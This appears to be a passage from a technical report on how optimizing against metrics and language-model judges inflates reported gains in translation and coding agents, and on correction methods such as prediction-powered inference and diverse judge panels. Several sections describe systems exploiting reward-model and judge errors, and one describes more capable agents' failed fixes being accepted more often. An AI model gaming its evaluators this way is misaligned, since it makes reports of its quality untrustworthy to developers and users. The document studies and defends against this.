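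A judge may score a damaged translation lower but penalize the error too little to keep it out of selected translations. In a 2021 WMT test, COMET mostly preferred a correct translation to one with swapped numbers, yet selecting candidates with COMET increased number errors. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so other differences can easily outweigh a small penalty for a wrong number. Comparing the penalties for different errors is more informative than checking only whether the damaged translation scores lower.

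Amrhein and Sennrich measured COMET's penalty as 0.037 for a changed number and 0.232 for a changed noun, which allows a rough estimate of how much a reported gain is inflated. Suppose training puts a wrong number into an extra 5% of sentences, and a wrong number deserves the same penalty as a wrong noun. The average score should then fall by about 0.012 but would fall by only about 0.002, so the reported gain would be about 0.01 too high.

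Amrhein and Sennrich used a simple pattern-matching program to compare the numbers in each source sentence with those in its translation. Even the English–German human reference had an overlap of only 93.5%, because the program counts some valid translations as errors, such as "15:00" for "3 pm". A manual check found that these false alarms affected about 3% of numbers whether BLEU, chrF++ or COMET had selected the translation, so they largely cancel out when a developer compares two systems.

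Dialect errors have to be counted differently. *LQM* (2026) examined translation between English and seven Arabic dialects, and found that the main problem when translating from English was failure to keep to the target dialect. A word-overlap metric, spBLEU, correlated at only 0.29 with error scores based on human annotation. *Tradutor* (2025) built a translation system for European Portuguese and used a classifier to count how many translated documents were in that variety instead of Brazilian Portuguese. The classifier can be wrong when a text has no features that distinguish the two. A similar count for Egyptian Arabic might have helped Cohere detect its 2025 system's apparent drift towards standard Arabic.

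This test finds only the errors that someone thought to look for. Counting refusals would have exposed the model that rejected writing requests, but a developer checking for wrong names and numbers would have found nothing unusual.

### Correcting scores with MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues' MintAdjust goes a step further and tries to remove the inflation. Its basic assumption is that the ordinary relation between metrics, learned from translations that no metric helped to choose, can predict what the interfering metric's score should have been. With COMET as the interfering metric, the procedure is:

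1. Take translations of the test set from a system that did not use metrics to choose its output, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores.
3. Score the translations of every system under comparison with the other metrics.
4. Feed these scores into the regression model, and use its predictions in place of the real COMET scores.

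Pombal and colleagues used chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX as the other metrics. For each language pair, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on greedy translations by Tower-v2. They then tested the method on 11 language pairs from WMT24, where Tower-v2 had used COMET to select its translations. They measured soft pairwise accuracy, or agreement with human raters, on system pairs that included Tower-v2.

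| Pairs compared | Unadjusted COMET | MintAdjust |
|---|---|---|
| Tower-v2 and every other system | 0.8277 | 0.8278 |
| Tower-v2 and strong systems only | 0.6775 | 0.6846 |

On average, the adjustment made practically no difference across all pairs and helped slightly among strong systems. The average across all pairs includes larger changes in both directions, with accuracy rising from 0.548 to 0.602 in English–Japanese but falling from 0.814 to 0.715 in English–Ukrainian. Among strong systems, English–Japanese accuracy rose only from 0.301 to 0.316, so the adjusted scores still disagreed badly with the raters.

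Other versions did better. Using only reference-based metrics as inputs, and training on translations from all the other systems, raised accuracy across all pairs to 0.866. With only reference-free metrics, it was 0.820. Pombal and colleagues could compare these versions because they had human ratings of the same test set, but a developer without such ratings would not know which one to choose.

The method also cannot remove an error that affects all its inputs. If COMET selection raises XCOMET and MetricX scores without a matching gain in translation quality, the regression model also predicts a high COMET score. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs are biased, but they expect the bias to be weaker than COMET's and expect that combining several metrics will dilute it.

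### Why clean results cannot rule out inflation

Scores that move in opposite directions, a pair of positive contrasts or a jump in wrong names can reveal an inflated score. But a system can pass all five tests and still have one. Afrin and Shihab proved that the judges' scores alone do not determine how much of their agreement comes from true quality and how much from shared error.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate several diagnostic tests for a disease and have no definitive test to compare them with. They often fit a model that assumes the tests err independently, then check for pairs that agree more than the model predicts. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four diagnostic tests, two of which had correlated errors. The standard checks identified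 the correlated pair only 10–12% of the time, and wrongly flagged the other two tests as correlated 50–65% of the time. This is probably because the model treats agreement between the correlated tests as evidence of disease, which makes the other two look faulty. Two related judges could distort an estimate of quality in the same way.

Extra assumptions can separate quality from shared error, if they hold. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the scores of several judges as a mixture of true quality, shared biases and direct connections between particular judges. One version of the method assumes that the strongest factor the judges share is quality. Across 12 benchmarks, *CARE* reduced the error of combined scores by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges.

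Optimization can break this assumption because it makes outputs more similar in quality while pushing them towards the judges' shared errors. Once quality varies less than the shared error does, the strongest common factor is the error. Where the assumption may fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a small set of examples rated by people.

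## Using a small human-labelled sample to measure the true gain

Human raters can measure the true gain by scoring outputs from before and after training, but a small gain takes many ratings to confirm. Prediction-powered inference reduces that number by combining human ratings of a random sample with a judge's scores for a much larger set. The estimate is unbiased even when the judge is biased, because the method uses the human ratings to estimate the judge's average error and correct for it. Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced the framework in 2023, though Arun Chaganty and others had used an equivalent method in 2018 to evaluate language systems.

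### Adding a correction to the judge's average

For a single system, the judge scores *N* outputs, and the judge and human raters both score another *n* drawn at random from the same source. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the estimate as

mean judge score on the *N* outputs + mean of (human − judge) on the *n* outputs.

If the judge overrates outputs by 6 points on average, the second term comes to about −6 and cancels the error.

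To measure a gain, a developer applies the same idea to differences. For each test item *i*, let *Dᵢ* be the human rating of the new system's output minus that of the old system's output, and let *Fᵢ* be the same difference in the judge's scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, estimate the gain as

*λ* × (mean of *F* on the *N* unlabelled items) + mean of (*D* − *λF*) on the *n* labelled items.

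The weight *λ* controls how much the judge contributes to the estimate and allows the judge and the raters to use different scales. At *λ* = 0, the estimate is the plain average of the human differences.

Suppose the judge measures an average gain of 4.0 points on 2,000 unlabelled sentences. On 200 labelled sentences, the judge measures 4.4 and raters find 1.5. The estimated gain is 1.5 + *λ*(4.0 − 4.4), which is 1.1 points with *λ* = 1 and 1.3 with *λ* = 0.5. Both estimates are slightly below the raters' 1.5 because the judge's lower average on the unlabelled sentences suggests that the labelled ones happened to favour the new system. If shared error added another 10 points to the judge's difference on every sentence, the estimate would not change.

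The most precise estimate uses *λ* = Cov(*D*, *F*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*F*)], which a developer can calculate from the labelled sample. If *λ* is poorly chosen, the estimate is still unbiased but can be less precise than one based on the ratings alone.

### Both versions need fresh labels

Reusing a correction estimated from human ratings of the old model leaves all the inflation in the measured gain, at least in the simplest case. There, the correction subtracts the average scoring error for the old model from both models' scores, so the difference between them doesn't change.

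For judges that mark answers right or wrong, an old correction can make matters worse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a pass rate with the judge's error rates:

estimated accuracy = (pass rate − share of wrong answers passed) / (share of correct answers passed − share of wrong answers passed).

In the earlier example, the judge passes 90% of correct answers. Training raised the share of wrong answers it passes from 20% to 40%, so the pass rate rose from 62% to 70% while accuracy stayed at 60%. Correcting the new pass rate with the old error rates gives an estimated accuracy of (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 71%. This is a false gain of 11 points, larger than the 8-point rise in the uncorrected pass rate. Using error rates from fresh labels on the new model's answers gives (0.70 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), which is the correct 60%.

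The denominator is smaller than 1 for any imperfect judge, so dividing by it amplifies any change in the error rates that the old labels don't reflect. Fiedler found the same problem when two different models share one set of calibration labels.

The old model's outputs also need new ratings if the existing ratings cover different test items or come from different raters. When the same person rates both models' outputs for an item, that person's general strictness and much of the item's difficulty cancel out in the difference between the ratings. In the WMT22 English–German data, Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that rating the two systems on separate items more than doubled the variance of the human estimate.

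### Judge errors across versions of coding agents

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) measured how much a judge's errors change from one version of a coding agent (a language model that edits software to fix reported faults) to the next. Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions in advance from 35 public submissions to the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and compared them on 250 issues. Automated tests had already determined whether each fix worked, so Li used their results in place of human labels. GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the fixes without seeing the test results. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable partway through, and Li left it out of the main analysis.

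On the same issues, all three judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed fixes from the weaker half. The judges still ranked the 35 agents fairly well, but they were less reliable at telling whether a new version was better than its predecessor. After one update to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, its success rate fell by 0.4 points according to the tests but rose by 9.6 points according to GPT-6 Sol.

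Across the 20 pairs and three judges, the measured difference between versions was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised this error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The correction divides by a number that was typically between 0.19 and 0.38, which multiplied both sampling noise and any change in the judge's errors by roughly three to five. In simulations where the judges' errors did not depend on the agent, the same correction still increased the average error by a factor of 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

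Li did not train the agents on these judges' scores, so the errors shifted without any deliberate optimization against the judges. A developer who has trained on a related judge has more reason to expect such a shift. However, the agents differed in many ways besides capability, so the study cannot show why the stronger agents' failures were more convincing.

### How many ratings a judge can save

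Suppose the true gain is 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the human differences between the two versions have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, a developer without a judge needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 2² = 784 items.

Each item needs two ratings, one per version. Kocmi and colleagues report that English–Japanese raters at WMT25 took about 90 seconds per passage. At that speed, the 1,568 ratings would take about 39 hours.

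With the best *λ*, the variance of the estimated gain is

(Var(*D*)/*n*) × [1 − *ρ*² *N*/(*N* + *n*)],

where *ρ* is the correlation between the human and judge differences across items. Even with unlimited judge scores, the variance cannot fall below (1 − *ρ*²) times its value without the judge. Each human label is then worth at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²) labels.

| Correlation *ρ* | Labels saved, at best | Items to label |
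|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 784 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 753 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 659 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 588 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 400 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the judge saves about ten hours of rating. If the judge scores only 2,000 unlabelled items, the developer needs about 635 labelled items instead of 588.

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this limit when outputs are scored as right or wrong. They also prove that *ρ*² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, so the judge saves at most half the labels, however many outputs it scores. In their experiments on MMLU and on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, larger savings occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. A judge can agree closely with the true scores and still save few labels or have a large bias. For example, a judge that agrees with the truth on 85% of answers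 overstates a model's accuracy by 15 points if all its mistakes are wrong answers marked as right.

A judge usually helps less when comparing two systems than when measuring one. Two versions of a system tend to succeed and fail on the same items, which leaves less variation for the judge to predict. In Li's coding data, the median correlation between judge and test results was 0.31 for a single agent but 0.21 for the difference between two versions. With 80 labelled issues, the 95% interval for the difference was 14.9 points wide without a judge and 14.2 with one, a reduction of about 5%. With *λ* fixed at 1, the judge's noise widened the interval to 19.8 points.

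A better rating method can reduce the number of items people need to label by as much as a judge can. The side-by-side display in *Contrastive ESA* cut the average gap between raters from 20 points to 17. If rater noise accounted for nearly all the variance, this would reduce the number of items by about 28%, slightly more than a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would.

### Which translation metrics save the most

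Gao, Sicilia and Shi calculated these savings for the metrics in several WMT tests. For each pair of translation systems, they took the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores on each segment, then squared the correlation between the two across segments. The average over all pairs is the share of human labels the metric would save, assuming plenty of unlabelled text. The table gives this share as a percentage, using whichever version of MetricX did best in each test.

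| Metric | English–German 2022 | English–Russian 2022 | Chinese–English 2022 | English–Chinese 2023 | Japanese–English 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 15.5 | 13.5 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| COMET | 14.0 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 14.9 | 9.6 |
| CometKiwi | 10.1 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 18.6 | 9.1 |
| BLEURT | 10.2 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| chrF | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| BLEU | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

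The best metric in each test, including those not listed, would save between 9% and 19% of the labels. A metric can rank systems well and still save few labels. For Japanese–English, BLEU had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.89 but would save less than 2% of the labels, because it predicts the differences on individual segments poorly.

These averages include all kinds of system pairs. For a system tuned on COMET, the saving from using COMET may be smaller than the averages in the table, since optimization tends to weaken the correlation between a judge's scores and quality. A developer can use a small pilot sample to calculate the saving for the two versions being compared. If the metric is nearly useless, *λ* will be close to zero and the estimate will depend almost entirely on the human ratings.

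The modest savings don't justify skipping the human ratings. When Gao, Sicilia and Shi calculated 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA scores alone, the intervals were narrow but contained the difference measured by human ratings only about 30% of the time. Adding human labels brought that rate close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

In simulations with 20 labelled items and no true difference, the standard test detected an improvement in 7–12% of trials instead of 5%. Errors in estimating *λ* and the variances from so few labels were a major cause. A permutation test, like the one used in soft pairwise accuracy, kept the false-positive rate close to 5%. Li suggests about 40 labelled tasks as a rough minimum.

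### Why the labelled items must be a random sample

The correction is an average over the labelled items, so it applies to the whole test set only if those items represent it. A developer who labels only items on which two judges disagree will miss the errors that both judges share, which are the ones that make an improvement self-confirming. Developers may prefer to label disagreements because at least one judge must be wrong in each.

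The developer can label extra disagreements if every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection and each label is weighted by the inverse of that chance. Suppose the judges disagree on 400 of 2,000 sentences. The evaluating judge overstates the gain by 6 points on those sentences and by 1 point on the other 1,600, which is 2 points overall. The developer labels 100 sentences from each group. A simple average of the labelled sentences gives an overstatement of 3.5 points. Weighting the disagreements by 4 and the other sentences by 16 gives the correct 2 points.

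Even with correct weights, oversampling disagreements may not narrow the interval. When Li tried it on the coding agents with 80 labelled issues, the interval was 15.0 points wide, compared with 14.2 for a random sample.

The sample must be random, which also limits how developers can reuse the WMT25 ratings, since they cover only the passages that systems translated most differently. A correction learned from these ratings may be wrong for passages that all systems translate similarly.

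### When the human ratings are weak

The method removes the judge's bias relative to the raters, so the result can only be as good as the ratings. At WMT25, all the raters for a language pair scored one common set of translations, and Kocmi and colleagues correlated their scores:

| Language pair | Raters | Correlation between raters |
|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 |
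| English–Italian | 7 | 0.51 |
| English–Japanese | 40 | 0.28 |
| English–Chinese | 39 | 0.23 |
| English–Maasai | 4 | 0.17 |

These figures depend on the translations as well as on the raters. In Egyptian Arabic, average scores ranged from 0.9 for the worst system to 78.5 for the human translation, so raters could easily agree on which translations were bad. The systems rated for English–Chinese all averaged between 70 and 89, so raters had to agree on much smaller differences. English–Czech and Czech–German had only one rater each, so rater agreement for those pairs is unknown.

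Random disagreement among raters does not bias the estimated gain, but it makes the gain harder to detect and limits how much a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed. If a judge's score differences correlated at 0.7 with those from perfectly reliable ratings, the judge would reduce the labels needed by 49%. If only 28% of the variance in real ratings reflects quality, the reduction falls to 0.49 × 0.28, or 14%. With a fixed number of ratings, a developer usually learns more by rating new items than by rating the same items twice, because new items help average out both differences between items and rater noise. A small set of repeated ratings is still useful for measuring that noise.

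Errors that raters share are more serious, because collecting more ratings does not remove them. When a metric has learned the same errors from their ratings, the human and judge differences agree, so the correction does not remove the errors either.

Training can also make raters less accurate. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and others found that training a model on human feedback can lead people to accept more of its wrong answers. Li sees a counterpart in evaluation, where the judges increasingly accepted failed fixes, and found the same pattern in a later test of eight configurations of another coding agent. Persuasive writing by more capable agents does not appear to explain the pattern. The judges in the main experiment saw only the code, and when Li added the agent's closing message in a randomized test, acceptance of failed fixes changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, which was not significant.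 Li has also prepared a blind review by two people but has no results yet, so it is not known whether people would mistakenly accept the same fixes.

Raters are harder to fool if they can check an answer against something the model did not write, such as test results or a reliable solution. These references can also be wrong. Li gave GPT-5.5 the software maintainers' solutions and asked it to review a sample of the fixes. Among fixes that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted, it disputed the test result for 23%. Some of the tests may have been stricter than the original issue required.

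Sometimes the judge and the labels measure different things. Li also compared two customer-service agents, one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on GPT-4o. On retail tasks, GPT-4o was 9 points behind according to the benchmark's reward, which checks only the final state of a database, but almost 18 points ahead according to the judge, GPT-6 Sol. The written policy prohibited agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, and the Claude agent broke this rule in every conversation. GPT-6 Sol often cited the rule when it rejected conversations that the reward had counted as successes. Labels based on the reward would treat GPT-6 Sol's enforcement of the policy as an error, so before collecting any labels, the developer has to decide whether following the policy counts as part of quality.

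## Choosing evaluators whose errors differ

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often use a panel of language-model judges and average their scores or take a majority vote. A panel helps if its members make different mistakes. Studies from 2026 found that these judges share so many mistakes that a panel of nine can be about as informative as two judges with independent errors.

### The effective number of votes

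Suppose a panel has *m* judges. Each judge's error has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of *r*. The panel's average error then has variance

(1/*m*²)[*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*rσ*²] = (*σ*²/*m*)[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

If the judges erred independently, this variance would be *σ*² divided by the size of the panel. The effective number of votes is the size of the independent panel that would have the same error variance:

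*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Nine judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of *r* = 0.4 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.4), or about 2.1, independent judges. Doubling the number to eighteen raises this only to 2.3, and no number of judges can raise it above 1/*r*, or 2.5.

The formula measures only how much averaging reduces the judges' errors. Two accurate judges may still be better than ten poor ones whose errors are independent.

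### The 2024 case for mixed panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing one large judge with several small ones from different companies. The panel consisted of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On a set of factual questions, its verdicts agreed with human ones at a Cohen's *κ* of 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4, which cost seven to eight times as much to run as the panel.

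Much of that advantage came from a poor prompt for GPT-4. Telling it not to overthink raised its *κ* to 0.725, and Haiku alone reached 0.749. The panel's clearer benefit was reducing self-preference. On one dataset, each judge overrated its own answers more than the other judges did. If one judge in three overrates a system by 6 points and the others are accurate, the average is 2 points too high, but if all three overrate it by 6 points, the average is 6 points too high.

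### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often judges err together. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI and SNLI), or which of two explanations fits a story better (AlphaNLI). A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two responses. Each test had 1,000 items.

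| Test | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94% accuracy on MNLI. A panel can still be a reasonable choice when a developer lacks the labelled data needed to identify the best judge. But unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, since all nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them.

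Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. On MNLI, two judges from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, and two from different companies 0.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Asking the judges to reason before answering also lowered it, to 1.94. Neither of the two more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting.

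Some of these "errors" are matters of opinion, since people also disagreed about many of the items. Even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, though, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, far below nine.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used a panel of 32 models on the same three language tasks. By Kohli's formula, the panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes. They also compared the panel with randomly chosen people by measuring how far each group's labels were from the full distribution of human labels. On MNLI, one random person's label has an average squared distance of about 0.454, and the labels from *m* people have a distance of 0.454/*m*. The panel's distance was 0.197, so it was worth about 2.3 people. On the other tasks it was worth 3.8 and 3.4. They projected that doubling the panel to 64 judges would add only about 0.1.

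The same panel was equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people on another measure, which counts the distinct patterns in the judges' errors. Li, Yu and Li prove that this kind of diversity can increase while the panel's average moves further from the human labels, so a high diversity score does not guarantee a better panel.

Careful selection helped a little. In panels of the five or seven most accurate judges, replacing up to two with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd raised diversity by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The panels were chosen and scored on the same items, so luck may account for part of the improvement.

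Panels also have trouble with more practical work. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to grade plans in which a model calls a series of software tools. A program graded the same plans against verified solutions. When the judges graded plans for the hardest requests without seeing the solutions, their average agreement with the program was between 78% and 80%, even though they ranged from a 20-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4. Combining all six gave 79.5%, about the same as the best judge alone.

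Part of the problem was the prompt, which told every judge to give full marks by default. Changing the default to half marks raised agreement by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest plan-writing models, but by at most 1 point for the other three. All six judges used the same prompt, so adding a seventh judge with that prompt would not have fixed the fault.

### Accurate judges and faulty labels

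More accurate judges can have more strongly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
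| These three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes had the most accurate majority. But on a safety dataset where the leading models were less accurate, the panel of 11 did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok. Adding weaker judges can therefore help only if their different errors make up for their lower accuracy.

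Faulty reference labels could explain part of the high correlation among the leading models. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and two judges each make independent errors on 5% of pairs. Where the label is wrong, both judges will usually give the right answer, so both will appear mistaken. This gives their apparent errors a correlation of 0.40. A weak judge with a real error rate of 34% would have an apparent correlation of only 0.08 with either of them. Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern, with an average correlation of 0.07 between leading and small models. They found that random label errors hardly change the correlation in their main panel, but that panel consists of small models, for which the effect should be slight.

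Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that independent noise in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Comparing the judges with two references whose errors are independent would remove the effect, but such references are hard to find. When they used two judges from different model families as references, the two references' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

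Treating correlated votes as independent also makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on samples of 100 response pairs. In one category, 79% of the samples showed a significant difference between the responses when they treated each sample's 1,000 votes as independent, compared with 52% when they treated each pair as a single observation. Developers should therefore calculate confidence intervals from the number of test items, not the number of votes.

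### Errors shared with the training judge

A panel's effective number of votes depends on how its members' errors correlate with one another. The bias in a measured gain depends on how their errors correlate with those of the training judge. In the two-judge model, the panel's average score overstates the gain by

*k* × (average covariance with the training judge's error) / sd(*T*).

With 20 candidates, the true gain was 1.32, but a related judge measured 1.98. Nine judges that all have the shared error *S* also measure 1.98 on average, because averaging cancels only their private errors. A panel of one related and two unrelated judges measures 1.54. Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.4 with one another, but not at all with the training judge's, give an unbiased estimate, averaging 1.32, though it is about as noisy as an estimate from two independent judges.

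Using several kinds of judge does not guarantee a fair evaluation. AutoRank, for instance, mixed prompted language models with trained metrics and still favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT.

### Ensembles used for training

An ensemble can also serve as the training judge, where the aim is to improve the system and even judges with correlated errors can help. Suppose the system selects among 20 candidates using the average score of five judges whose errors have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5. The true gain rises from 1.32 with one judge to 1.48 with five, and would reach 1.70 if the five judges' errors were independent.

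The ensemble does not make the evaluation more trustworthy. An evaluating judge with the same shared error would now measure a gain of 2.21, and a third of that gain would still be spurious. A developer who puts every good judge into the training ensemble also has none left for evaluation.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine reward models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting from the average a penalty that grows with the variance among the scores. The average can still be too high if one member greatly overrates an output. The lowest score avoids this as long as at least one member does not overrate the output. The study's preference labels came from a model, not from people.

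Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model with different random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the sample of training text, and made five reward models from each copy. All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary preference data, but they disagreed about outputs that one of them had selected. Reward models built on the same copy as the selecting model rated its choices higher than reward models built on other copies did.

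Eisenstein and colleagues compared selected summaries of Reddit posts with the original system's summaries, using a larger T5 reward model as the judge. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on one pretrained copy and 90% for an ensemble built on five. Because the T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, they also used PaLM 2, a Google model that was not. After reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's evaluations showed more cases where further optimization made the summaries worse. The T5 judge had missed some of this decline, which is evidence of self-confirming improvement.

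Even in the most varied ensembles, the models rewarded some of the same faults. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the system's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Rewarding factual consistency made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, since a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, point out that running several reward models also takes more memory and computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as several output layers on one shared network, or a single model whose weights are the average of several models' weights. Sharing one pretrained network saves these resources but gives up the source of variety that helped most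 in the T5 experiments.

In Kovacs and colleagues' translation study, human raters confirmed the benefit of selecting with several metrics. Their judgments are stronger evidence for using ensembles in training than another judge's score would be, but they do not show that the same metrics could measure how large the improvement is.

### Why disagreement misses the common fault

Afrin and Shihab explain why a penalty for disagreement cannot stop a system from exploiting a fault that every judge has. Let each judge's error be *c* + *uⱼ*, where *c* is common to all *J* judges and *uⱼ* is private to judge *j*. If all these parts are independent, then

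variance of the average error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*

expected disagreement = [(*J* − 1)/*J*] Var(*u*),

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores around their average. With five judges and both variances at 0.5, the average error has a variance of 0.6 and the expected disagreement is 0.4. If the variance of the common error rises to 2, the average error's variance rises to 2.1, but disagreement stays at 0.4.

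They also limit how much the ensemble can overrate the best of *K* candidates. Apart from any constant offset, the expected overstatement is at most

√(2*v* log *K*),

where *v* is the variance of the average error if errors are normal. For *v* = 0.6 and 20 candidates, the limit is 1.90, about twice the actual overstatement of 0.89 in the normal model. The selected candidate's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the limit, on average.

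The proof assumes that all judges use the same scale and that extreme errors are no more frequent than under a normal distribution. It also assumes that extreme errors stay this rare as the search reacts to the judges' scores. Reinforcement learning can break the last assumption by moving the system towards unfamiliar outputs, and Afrin and Shihab do not claim that their result covers such cases.

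In one test on school mathematics problems, ensembles of up to five judges chose among 32 answers from a small model. Five judges selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average. Only 3% of the candidate answers were correct, so the result may not apply to stronger models. With 80 labelled pairs of answers, a version of the limit that used measured errors was too loose to be useful. A useful one would need an estimated 100,000 pairs.

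### Ways to make evaluators differ

Each way of varying the evaluators removes a different source of shared error:

| Change to the evaluation | Shared error it can remove | What can remain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another base model | Faults from pretraining | Faults in common human ratings or prompts | Lower accuracy if the new model is weaker |
| Other human ratings | Habits of one group of raters | Faults of the base model and mistakes most people make | New ratings, or older ones that fit the task less well |
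| Word-matching metric | Faults of neural models | Errors in the reference translation | Much lower accuracy, especially on paraphrases |
| Executable or factual check | Errors on the points it checks | Faults it does not check, and mistakes in the check | Narrow coverage |
| Task-based test | Preference for wording that does not help the user | Faults that do not affect the task | Few measurements per text |
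| Held-out judge | The training judge's private errors | Errors it shares with the training judge | Developers cannot use that judge for training |
| Secret judge | Tuning to the judge's known habits | Errors it shares with the training judge | Outsiders cannot inspect it |

Using different ratings and using different base models remove different kinds of shared error. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and others trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, then used one to train a chat assistant and the other to evaluate it. The two models' scores diverged as training continued. Splitting the data kept the reward models from learning the same accidental errors in individual ratings. But both halves would still contain any habits the raters had in common, and both reward models were built on the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the experiment may therefore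 have understated how much the assistant exploited its reward model's errors.

Word-matching metrics avoid both connections, but they can be too inaccurate to rely on. In Pombal and colleagues' test on WMT24 system pairs that included Tower-v2, chrF had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.596. COMET's was 0.828, even though Tower-v2 had used COMET to select translations.

Executable checks can be more reliable, but they also need testing. In Verma and colleagues' study, the grading program agreed with a human annotator on 92.7% of decisions overall but only 82.5% of decisions about tool inputs. The program marked down extra inputs that the tools accepted and the annotator considered harmless. Executable checks can also reveal when a panel of judges is wrong. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies panels that accept a database query only if every judge approves it, and compares their verdicts with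 the results of running the queries.

Few automatic checks would catch the mistranslation of *mit Ansage* as "with announcement". A task-based test could ask readers of the translation whether people should have seen the outbreak coming. Readers who saw "predictably" could answer, but those who saw "with announcement" probably could not. The test would miss awkward phrasing that left the meaning clear. If a language model answered instead of people, it might guess the meaning from the literal translation of the idiom, and the developer would again depend on a learned judge.

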